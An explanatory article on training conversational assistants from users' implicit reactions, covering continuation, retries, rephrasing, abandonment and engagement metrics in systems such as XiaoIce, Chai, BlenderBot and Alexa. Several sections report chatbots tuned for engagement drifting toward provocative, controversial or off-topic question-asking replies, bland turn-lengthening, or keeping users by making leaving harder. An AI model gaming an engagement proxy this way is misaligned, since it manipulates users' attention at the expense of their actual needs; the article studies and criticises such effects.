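# Users' continuation, follow-up questions and rephrasing as a noisy reward for conversational assistants

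## What a conversation log reveals, and how it can train an assistant

Implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of an assistant's answer that comes from what the user does next rather than from a requested rating. Assistants such as ChatGPT are built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the words most likely to follow a prompt. Their developers keep logs of what each side wrote and when, and can train later versions on the users' reactions. Search engines began to learn from users' clicks in a similar way in the early 2000s, and by 2019 researchers were applying the idea to chatbots.

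Suppose a user asks how to turn a spreadsheet column of text such as "03/04/2024" into proper dates, and the assistant replies with a formula. If the user then leaves, the formula may have worked, or it may have failed and the user went to a search engine instead. A follow-up question, such as whether the formula also handles times of day, may come from curiosity or from a gap in the answer. If the user rephrases the request, the answer probably missed the point, though some people rephrase because the first answer showed them what they actually wanted. Even "thanks, that's perfect" doesn't prove that the formula worked, because the user may not yet have noticed that it swapped day and month in every row.

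Real logs contain the same ambiguities. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found in two public collections of chats that users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant used inside Google, point out that developers can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand and satisfied by a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Silence is even harder to interpret, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains language models to imitate users, reports that people typically stop without giving the assistant any explicit feedback.

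### Training on the choices of paid raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train an assistant on human judgement, does not use the reactions of the assistant's users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to the answers it predicts a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the assistant by trial and error on further prompts so that its answers scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT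 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers have since varied this procedure. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists a separate step in which developers combine several raters' verdicts on the same answer, for instance by majority vote. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

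All of them rely on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in during training for the quality that is wanted. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use preference data as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model's score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what would serve the user. Those choices are also only relative, so the answer a rater picks may just be the less wrong of the two.

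### Why developers look to logs

Paid comparisons are expensive. Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as small. The supply of comparisons grows only as fast as the labeling budget, whereas logs grow with use. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) give this as a main reason for training on conversations. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Most such conversations are not used to improve the model.

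Logs also contain the requests that people really make. Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University took 500 requests from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and 500 from each of two standard sets of rated answers. They then measured how much the requests in each sample differed in meaning. WildChat's requests were the most varied, scoring 0.865 against 0.848 and 0.751 for the rated sets. The lead over the more varied of the two rated sets is small, so variety alone would be a weak argument for using logs.

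A stronger argument is that the raters are not the users, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. Their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia who were paid to follow the researchers' instructions and could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Some direct evidence suggests that outsiders and users judge differently. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that after Meta put a chatbot online that year, crowdworkers who reviewed its public users' reactions agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes, though we can't tell from these figures who was right.

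Coyne separates three roles for raters that developers tend to confuse: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying independent evidence about some fact, and deciding with authority because they represent the public. The users in a conversation log fit only the evidence role well, because they know what they were trying to get done but have never read the designers' guidelines and weren't chosen as a representative sample.

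Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but hardly anyone presses them. Nam and colleagues followed 372 developers at Google over nine weeks of 2025. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, while an automatic check of their next messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrasings. Rules based on word overlap identified these messages and a language model checked them, so the counts show how often users repeated or rephrased a request, but not how many of those messages expressed dissatisfaction.

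Rating rates depend on the product. On an experimental public chatbot described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, and 19% of conversations contained one. Reactions in the text are even more common, at least in conversations with more than one exchange. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports some form of feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations in WildChat, and in 454 of 1,000 from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. These are shares of conversations, not messages, and they exclude conversations that ended after one exchange.

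### The pieces of an interaction

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses *x* for the conversation history up to and including the user's latest request, *y* for the assistant's answer and *o* for the user's next message. In one of its examples, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet (*x*), the assistant replies "YES, water is wet" (*y*), and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only" (*o*). A conversation yields one triple for each answer that the user replied to, and the paper obtained around 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations. If the user leaves after an answer, there is no *o* and the method learns nothing from that answer, so a developer who wants to count leaving as evidence has to record it separately.

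The hidden quality *r*(*x*, *y*) is how good the answer was for that request, which no log records. Kleine Buening and colleagues define it as the particular user's reward, but the definition here has to be broader, because the spreadsheet user with the swapped dates is content with a bad answer. The observed signal *s* is the label or number the developer derives from the user's behaviour, such as +1 for thanks and −1 for a complaint, or 1 if the user sent any further message and 0 otherwise. The signal can also come from timing. Hong and colleagues flag an answer as skimmed when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and too soon for the answer's length.

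When a developer trains on *s* because *r* is unavailable, *s* is a proxy reward, just as the raters' choices were. Whose interests it serves depends on which behaviour the developer counts. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a company building on their model might want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users may not want.

### Explicit and implicit feedback, random and systematic error

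Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or an emoji reaction. A message like "I said YES or NO only" clearly shows displeasure, but it counts as implicit feedback because the user wrote it to get a better answer rather than to grade the last one. Usage varies. Jin and colleagues, for example, class corrections as explicit signals and keep "implicit" for cues such as frustration or disengagement.

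Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it is also distorted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that people who click the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group and may do so mainly when an answer was notably helpful or bad. A developer who looked only at those clicks would see too few of the ordinary answers.

How much these distortions matter depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Some errors are unrelated to what the answer said, as when a user abandons a good answer because the doorbell rings, or presses the wrong button. These largely average out when a developer compares two kinds of answer over many thousands of conversations. But if users give thanks for a warm tone whether or not the content is correct, warm answers will look better than they are, and ten times as many conversations will only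 make the developer more confident in the mistake. Error whose rate changes with the style or content of the answer is called response-dependent noise, and it is the main worry about training on users' reactions.

Paid ratings also contain systematic errors, so they are an imperfect standard for judging signals from a log. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two sets of RLHF-style ratings and found that the raters' inconsistencies were systematic. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can change what raters reward, even when each works alone, and that a reward model trained on their choices can learn this change.

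### From search clicks to chatbots

Learning from behaviour instead of ratings matured in web search. Search engines had needed experts to judge which pages were relevant to which queries, which was slow and expensive. In *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data*, Joachims (2002) trained a ranking on the log of queries and clicks, and for one group of users it beat Google after a couple of hundred training examples. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) then used an eye tracker to test how reliable clicks were, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in Web Search*. Students looked up answers through Google while the researchers, for some of them, secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. The students favoured links near the top even when they had looked at more relevant ones lower down, which the researchers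 called trust bias. Their clicks also depended on how good the surrounding results were. A click was therefore a poor absolute measure of relevance, but clicks could be used to infer which results people preferred to others, and these preferences matched human relevance judgements reasonably well if the inference accounted for the order of the results. Radlinski and Joachims had by then extended the method, in *Query Chains*, to people who reword a query several times to find the same thing, which is the closest precedent for rephrasing in a chat.

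*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to conversation. It introduced a "self-feeding chatbot", a small-talk program that collected its own training data. After each user message, a classifier estimated how satisfied the user was on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the program saved the message as an example of how a person would continue the conversation. If it was below 0.5, the program apologised, asked "What should I have said instead?" and saved the reply as a correction. The method was only partly implicit, because one of its two sources of data was a direct question and the classifier had been trained on explicit ratings (1,000 in the main experiments).

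A classifier that read the user's reaction caught mistakes far better than rules based on the program's own uncertainty. On a measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.84 and the best uncertainty rule 0.56. The harvested examples also made the program better at picking the reply a human had actually given out of 20 candidates. A program trained on 20,000 lines of human conversation picked correctly 30.3% of the time, and 39.7% once the researchers added 60,000 examples of each harvested type. With 131,000 human lines to start from, the gain was only 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. The "users" were crowdworkers paid to chat, and the test did not measure whether anyone liked the retrained program better.

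Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot to imitate its own well-received replies, but its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4% with the full set of human conversations, and from 30.3% to 22.7% with the smaller set. Part of the drop may come from the test, which rewards sounding like a human rather than like the chatbot. But the researchers also reported negative results from training a stricter classifier, on more than 34,000 rated examples, to pick out the chatbot's really good replies.

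## Whether the user keeps talking

Hancock and colleagues' classifier used the text of the user's message. A simpler signal uses only continuation, meaning whether the user sent another message or left. Computing it for every answer in a log requires neither a rater nor a language model.

The argument for counting continuation in an answer's favour is that writing back takes time. A user who finds a chatbot dull can leave, so one who keeps talking presumably has a reason to. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) reasoned this way in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, where they trained a chatbot on the signal but called it a coarse proxy. The reasoning fits best when the user came for the conversation itself. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, by contrast, has good reason to write again only if the formula fails. For requests like that, continuation may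 need to count against the answer.

### Leaving because the answer was enough

Search engineers faced this problem earlier, when users looked at a page of results and clicked on nothing. They called such a query abandoned and usually counted it against the results. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google defined an exception. They called an abandonment good if the results page itself met the user's need, so that the user had no reason to click or reword the query. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast at the top of the page and leave. According to the summary in *Why Don't You Click* (2021), they found that a large amount of abandonment on computers and phones was good, especially on phones.

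Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, connect the new interpretation to search engines starting to show answers as well as links. Assistants give answers instead of links, so the problem should be worse for them. People also leave for reasons unrelated to quality. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) mentions interruptions and searches with no particular aim.

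*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often abandoned queries succeed at Microsoft now that language models write answers on the results page. Trained judges used logs and video recordings of search sessions to decide whether each of 6,904 queries had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned queries successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click unsuccessful. Treating every abandonment in this sample as a failure would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right. The researchers oversampled the harder kinds of session, so the percentages don't describe Microsoft's traffic as a whole. The judges also had to infer success from the logs and recordings, because nobody asked the users.

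Context helps to separate good departures from bad ones. Hwang and colleagues' model is more likely to predict success if the user spent meaningful time on the results page, did not scroll far down it, and did not then reword the query in a way that suggests difficulty. No single clue is enough, since a long stay can mean careful reading or a failed search. The researchers scored the model by averaging the shares of successes and failures it correctly identified, so guessing would score 0.5. On abandoned queries it scored 0.68, against 0.45 for an earlier rule. It still misclassified about one departure in three, even with scrolling data and thousands of human judgements to learn from, and a log that contains only messages provides much less evidence.

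Misreading why users leave can change product decisions. In one of Microsoft's experiments, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment, in which users leave satisfied without clicking. The combined measure of success did not change significantly, but a team that looked only at clicks would have seen a clear improvement.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014, and it attracted over 660 million users. Developers usually judge a task chatbot by the share of tasks it completes, which makes little sense for a companion because people use it for the conversation itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, instead proposed conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between the chatbot and a user in one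 session. They tuned XiaoIce by trial and error to maximize expected CPS.

A chatbot can lengthen a conversation without improving it. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" sometimes raises the number of conversation turns per session (CPS). A skill such as booking tickets can lower CPS because it completes the user's task in fewer turns. The researchers therefore averaged CPS over one to six months of conversations with millions of active users. They expected that few people would return to a chatbot that was always bland, and that useful skills would strengthen users' relationship with the chatbot.

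The longer window solves only part of the problem. A user who gives up on the chatbot has no further sessions, so they drop out of the average instead of lowering it. If their sessions were short, the average rises. CPS is therefore safer to read alongside the number of active users, which Zhou and colleagues also tracked.

XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 14.6 for chatbots in a competition run by Amazon, but those served different users in a different setting, so the gap is weak evidence about reply quality. One text conversation in China lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours. The team later limited sessions to 30 minutes to protect users' health, although it was aiming for more turns.

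### Chai Research's experiments

CPS measures a whole system, whereas Chai Research used continuation to label individual replies. People use the company's app to chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method and the company's tests on its users.

Suppose the chatbot gave *L* replies in a conversation. The label *y* of reply number *i* is

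*y*ᵢ = 1 if *i* ≤ *L* − *K*, and *y*ᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where 1 stands for engaging, 0 for not engaging, and *K* is a cut-off that the developer chooses. In other words, a reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. Labels like these, which a program derives from behaviour without any human judgement, are called pseudo-labels. With *K* = 1, a conversation with six replies produces five 1s and a single 0 for the last reply. With *K* = 2, the last two replies both get a 0, on the theory that the user was already losing interest.

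The company trained a reward model, based on the small language model GPT-2, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. The company did not change the chatbot, which was a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J trained further on novels and other literature. For each user message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. Irvine and colleagues chose this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a quick first step before using reinforcement learning to change the chatbot.

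To see whether this worked, the company ran A/B tests, randomly assigning some users to the plain chatbot and others to the same chatbot with a reward model choosing its replies. It then compared the two groups' mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. This average is hard to measure because a few enormous conversations can dominate it, and collecting more data doesn't reliably make it more stable. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages.

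Conversations grew longer as the reward model was trained on more data. Across training sets of 62,000 to 24 million labelled replies, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. With all 24 million, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although about 14 points of that gain came from giving the reward model more of the preceding conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. A cut-off of *K* = 2 worked better than *K* = 1, and higher values brought no further gain. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but quadrupled the cost of running the chatbot.

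Whether users continued also depended on things other than what the chatbot wrote. When the researchers added one second of delay, mean conversation length fell by 3.01%, and with two seconds it fell by 6.10%. If long or elaborate replies are also slower, a reward based on continuation will penalize that style of reply for the delay, which makes the error response-dependent noise. The app also limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a spike at exactly 70. When the limit ends a conversation, the labelling rule, taken literally, counts the ending against the last reply.

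### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues note that companies often care most about retention, the share of users still using the product a given number of days after first using it. Retention is a poor training signal for single replies because a user who is still there on day 30 may have read hundreds of them, and developers can't tell from the logs which ones mattered. It is also slow to measure, since each test takes a month and every user has to stay with the same version of the chatbot. Developers therefore look for a signal they can observe after each reply that also predicts whether people return.

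Besides continuation, the researchers used retries as a signal. The app's retry button replaces a reply with a new attempt, and the retry rate is the share of replies that users regenerated at least once. The researchers labeled a reply 1 if the user did not retry it and 0 if they did. For a month, the company tested three reward models on separate groups of new users, alongside a group with no reward model. One model predicted whether the user would continue, another whether they would not retry, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the change relative to the group with no reward model.

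| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Predicting "no retry" barely changed conversation length, yet its effect on retention was twice as large. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so this difference is fairly clear, but the combined target's lead over "no retry" could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, an increase in length of up to 70% "translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. The month-long test doesn't support such a simple conversion, because the model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

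One plausible explanation is that the two labels are wrong in different cases. Under the continuation label, a bad reply counts as good if the user stays to argue with it, whereas a retry indicates that the user wanted the reply replaced. But the retry label also counts a dull reply as good when the user silently leaves. The combined target counts a reply as good only if both labels do. The retry rates don't explain the result, since they fell by about the same amount in all three groups.

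Chai's app also collected explicit feedback by asking users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding replies users dislike matters more than finding ones they love. The retention results are consistent with this, since a retry also marks a reply that the user disliked.

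All three reward models improved retention, so longer conversations and higher retention can go together. But the percentages are relative. If 10% of users had stayed for a month without a reward model, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%. Retention is also ambiguous, because people may return to a companion out of enjoyment, habit or loneliness, and a chatbot can keep them by making it harder to leave.

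### BlenderBot and the kinds of reply that users answer

Chai's tests measured what users did, but not how the chatbot's replies had changed. Pang and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, examined such changes using the public conversations of BlenderBot, which Meta put online in 2022. Their data contained 3.1 million chatbot replies and as many user messages, from August 2022 to January 2023.

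The researchers tried several ways to label a reply as good. The simplest counted a reply as good if the user sent any next message. Others required that message to have a minimum number of words, or to be both long enough and positive, as judged by existing sentiment or emotion classifiers. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score.

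Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the original BlenderBot, and a majority of five decided each comparison. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns show how often a language model, GPT-3.5, classified the replies as controversial, unfriendly or seeking information. Its answers to these simpler questions matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

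| Signal used to choose replies | Lead in preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any next message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
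| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting replies that were likely to get any next message did not make them more popular with the crowdworkers, and it made them controversial more often. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke the user into responding. Their classifier also gave the original replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so selection could raise the score only slightly, to 0.999. The increase in controversial replies was 15 in a sample of 200, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

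Selecting for joyful next messages worked better, raising preference by 9.5 points and halving the share of controversial replies. The researchers note that this reduction may discourage discussion of serious matters such as social injustice, so it may not always be an improvement. Selecting for next messages of at least 20 words produced the biggest gain in preference, 12 points, but those replies were also more often unfriendly than the original ones, perhaps because a long message from a user can be a tirade. These two gains in preference were the only ones statistically significant at the 5% level.

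Most of the signals made BlenderBot ask more questions, which is an easy way to get another message from the user. Some of these questions were off-topic. With the five-word signal, for example, 8% of replies were both off-topic and information-seeking, compared with 3% for the original chatbot.

The researchers also tried counting all the messages a user sent after a reply and applying a cut-off, much as Chai did. They tested cut-offs of 2, 3, 5 and 10 messages but dropped the idea because their classifiers' accuracy stayed below 60%. How much longer a conversation will last is hard to predict from one reply, since it also depends on how much time the user has and on everything the chatbot writes later. Chai's gains with *K* = 2 suggest that even a weak prediction can lengthen the average conversation when a company has far more data and applies it to every reply.

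Pang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read a single reply and prefer what was sensible, engaging and friendly. The crowdworkers could not tell whether real users would have stayed or come back, which Chai measured directly.

### Meta's later social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's characters, which people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team counted a reply as continued if the user wrote again within ten minutes. It trained models to predict continuation and other reactions, such as a thumbs-up emoji, but took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. It considered users' reactions too noisy for that role, even after extensive filtering.

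In a small study, the predictions of the model trained on continuation largely matched annotators' preferences about which version of the chatbot was better. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged the models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation without assessing the reply. It could also use how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

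Meta's team ended up using predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies, then selected from the ranked replies examples for the chatbot to imitate. This is close to Chai's method, except that Meta selected replies while preparing training data, and Chai did so during live conversations.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much those people used them. These results can't be credited to continuation, which played a minor part. They also don't establish that users were better off, because engagement was both the goal and the measure.

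### Conversation length in task assistants

Conversations with general assistants are often short. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a median of three exchanges per conversation for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the ShareChat collection, and a median of one for Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. In WildChat the median is two. Customer service conversations are also short. In a sample of 4,000 conversations with a company's service chatbot, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a median of three user messages, and 24.3% of users wrote only one.

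If a developer applied Chai's rule to such products with *K* = 1, every conversation would produce exactly one "bad" label, for its last answer, however good the answers were. The share of answers labelled bad would therefore be one divided by the average number of answers per conversation. Perplexity's conversations in ShareChat average 1.6 exchanges, so about 63% of its answers would be labelled bad. Gemini's average 11.2, so about 9% would be. That sevenfold difference reflects how people use the two products and does not measure which gives better answers.

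Within a single kind of task, a long conversation can be a sign of dissatisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) analysed 378 multi-turn programming conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Estimated satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer. Bug fixing made up between 11.5% and 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four turns, and about a quarter from the fifth turn. According to the paper, satisfaction fell largely because first answers missed what the user needed, which led to repeated corrections.

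A language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, assigned the satisfaction scores. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with more than 87% of the scores in it. But the reviewers treated complaints and corrections in the next message as evidence of dissatisfaction, so conversations full of corrections were bound to get low scores. Harder problems also take more turns, however good the answers are. The conversations also involved older models, and current ones may need fewer corrections. The result is still a good reason not to reward a coding assistant for longer conversations.

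Some developers of task assistants nonetheless count longer conversations as a success. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about sports data and revises itself over time. Its developers compared the original system in July 2026 with the revised one in October. The share of sessions with at least three questions was 1.5 times as high, and the share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high. The developers took both as signs of stronger engagement. But a user may ask three questions out of growing curiosity or because the first two attempts failed. The developers also did not assign users to the two systems at random, so the sporting calendar could explain part of the change.

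OpenAI took the opposite view of time spent in an August 2025 post about ChatGPT, writing, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It does pay attention to how often people return, according to Geekflare's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to Be More Helpful and Less Addictive*. Treating time spent and return visits differently is consistent with Chai's results, although the post is a statement of intent, not evidence of how OpenAI trains its models. Returning users also matter commercially, and OpenAI writes in the post that it hopes the people ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term.

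A company can also use retention to choose between versions of an assistant without training on it directly. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI does this with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In each cycle, real users try the chatbot's current instructions and up to three alternatives that clinicians have reviewed. The main measure is retention after one day. The paper defends this choice partly by arguing that longer-term clinical benefits can't be measured unless enough people come back. That is a reasonable argument for tracking retention, but the version that brings the most people back the next day may not be the one that helps them most. Slingshot AI also rejects any alternative that does worse than before in tests of safety or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

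## Rephrasing the request

A user who rephrases a request shows that they still need an answer to it. Rephrasing takes effort, because the user must read enough of the answer to reject it, guess what went wrong and write a new request. Few people would do this if the first answer had met their need. Further messages and follow-up questions can come from interest alone, so rephrasing is the clearest signal of the three. It can also help correct the mistake, because the new wording often supplies what the first lacked.

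### Reformulated searches

Much of the early evidence comes from web search, where researchers call a rephrased query a reformulation. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a searcher's next query shows if the last results were any good. The data were pairs of consecutive queries from one week of a commercial search engine's logs in 2011. For each pair, at least three judges used the results, the clicks and the surrounding queries to decide whether the first results had satisfied the searcher. Different judges decided whether the second query was a reformulation of the first. The researchers balanced the final sample of about 6,000 pairs, so its percentages don't describe ordinary searching.

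A classifier that used only the next query classified satisfaction correctly for 79% of the pairs. A rule that treated any click as satisfaction was right for 39%, and one that required a click followed by at least 50 seconds of reading was right for 61%. Combining next-query and click evidence raised accuracy to 84%. When the next-query classifier predicted dissatisfaction, it was right 98% of the time, but it detected only 68% of the dissatisfied searchers.

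The 98% figure probably overstates how reliable the signal is. The judges could see the next query when they decided whether the searcher was satisfied, so a reformulation may have influenced their verdict. The researchers also defined a reformulation as a query submitted in the hope of better results, which already implies some dissatisfaction.

A second dataset avoids this problem because its 218 searchers rated their own searches. They were satisfied with 90% of the tasks that took one query and 71% of those that took five. These ratings cover the whole task, so a satisfied searcher may still have disliked the first results.

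Similarity between queries also mattered. In failed tasks, people tended to express the same thing in different ways, while in successful ones they more often added something they had just learned. One person looking for practice material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, found the name "powerprep" on a page and used it in the next query. Successful searchers also waited longer between queries, an average of 91 seconds compared with 73 for unsuccessful ones. A quick second attempt in nearly the same words is therefore stronger evidence of failure than another query on the same subject.

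### How Alexa learned to replace failed requests

Amazon used rephrasings to correct requests automatically. Its voice assistant, Alexa, first turns speech into text and then interprets the text as a command, and either step can fail. For example, a request for the band Imagine Dragons might reach the second step as "play maj and dragons", and Alexa would reply that it couldn't find the artist. Some customers would give up or ask for something else, while others would repeat the request more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned from the customers who tried again. When the same faulty text came up later, the system replaced it with a version that had worked, without asking the customer to confirm.

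The system used three months of logs from millions of customers. It divided the logs into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer to one device with no gap longer than 45 seconds. It then grouped the requests by how Alexa had interpreted them, for example as "music, play, album: despicable me", so that different wordings of one command counted as the same state. The logs contained about a million states.

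The system also assigned each session an end state. It recorded a failure if the customer ended the session by interrupting Alexa, for instance by saying "stop", or by leaving after Alexa had failed to handle the request. It recorded every other session as a success, so "success" meant only that the log contained no sign of failure.

Next, the system counted how often each state led to each other state and turned the counts into probabilities. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state and every path eventually stops at an end state. To find a replacement *b* for a request *a*, the system calculated

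score(*b*) = (expected number of visits to *b* in a session that starts at *a*) × (probability that *b* leads directly to success).

This is the probability that a session starting at *a* ends in success with *b* as its last request. The system replaced the request with the highest-scoring state, or left it unchanged if that state was *a* itself.

### A worked example

The researchers illustrate the method with three sessions in which customers wanted the album *Despicable Me*. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, a later overview of Alexa's learning methods by Liu, Guo and colleagues, gives the customers' wording. In the table, S stands for a song called "stickable me", G for songs from "stickable me", A for an album called "stickable me" and D for the album "despicable me".

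| Requests in the session | States | End |
|---|---|---|
| "play stickable me", then "can you play stickable me" | S, S | Failure |
| "put on stickable me", then "play songs from stickable me", then "play despicable me" | S, G, D | Success |
| "play stickable me", then "play the album stickable me", then "play despicable me" | S, A, D | Success |

State S occurs four times. It leads once back to S, once to G, once to A and once to failure, so each of these steps has a probability of 1/4. G and A always lead to D, and D always leads to success. Let *p* be the probability that a session now at S eventually reaches D. Then

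*p* = ¼ × *p* + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0,

which gives ¾*p* = ½, or *p* = 2/3. Since D always succeeds, its score is also 2/3. S never led directly to success, so its own score is 0, and the system replaces "play stickable me" with "play despicable me". In practice it acted only on patterns that enough customers shared, since three sessions are far too few to estimate a probability.

Because the chain doesn't track how a customer reached a state, it can join parts of different sessions. If some customers moved from one wording to a second and gave up, while others started with the second and found a third that worked, the system could connect the first wording to the third. But the final wording may not ask for what the customer first wanted. Customers who fail repeatedly may settle for something generic, and the system learned to replace "play swaggy playlist" with "shuffle my songs".

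### How well the replacements worked

Annotators checked 5,679 replacements and found 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests to generate replacements reached only 55.2% on the same requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues then ran a randomized test on Alexa's customers for over two weeks. The replacements cut the defect rate (the share of interactions that seemed to leave the customer dissatisfied) by more than 30%. Three months after the release, the researchers compared each distinct replacement with leaving the request unchanged. Replacements that significantly lowered the defect rate outnumbered those that significantly raised it by 11.8 to 1.

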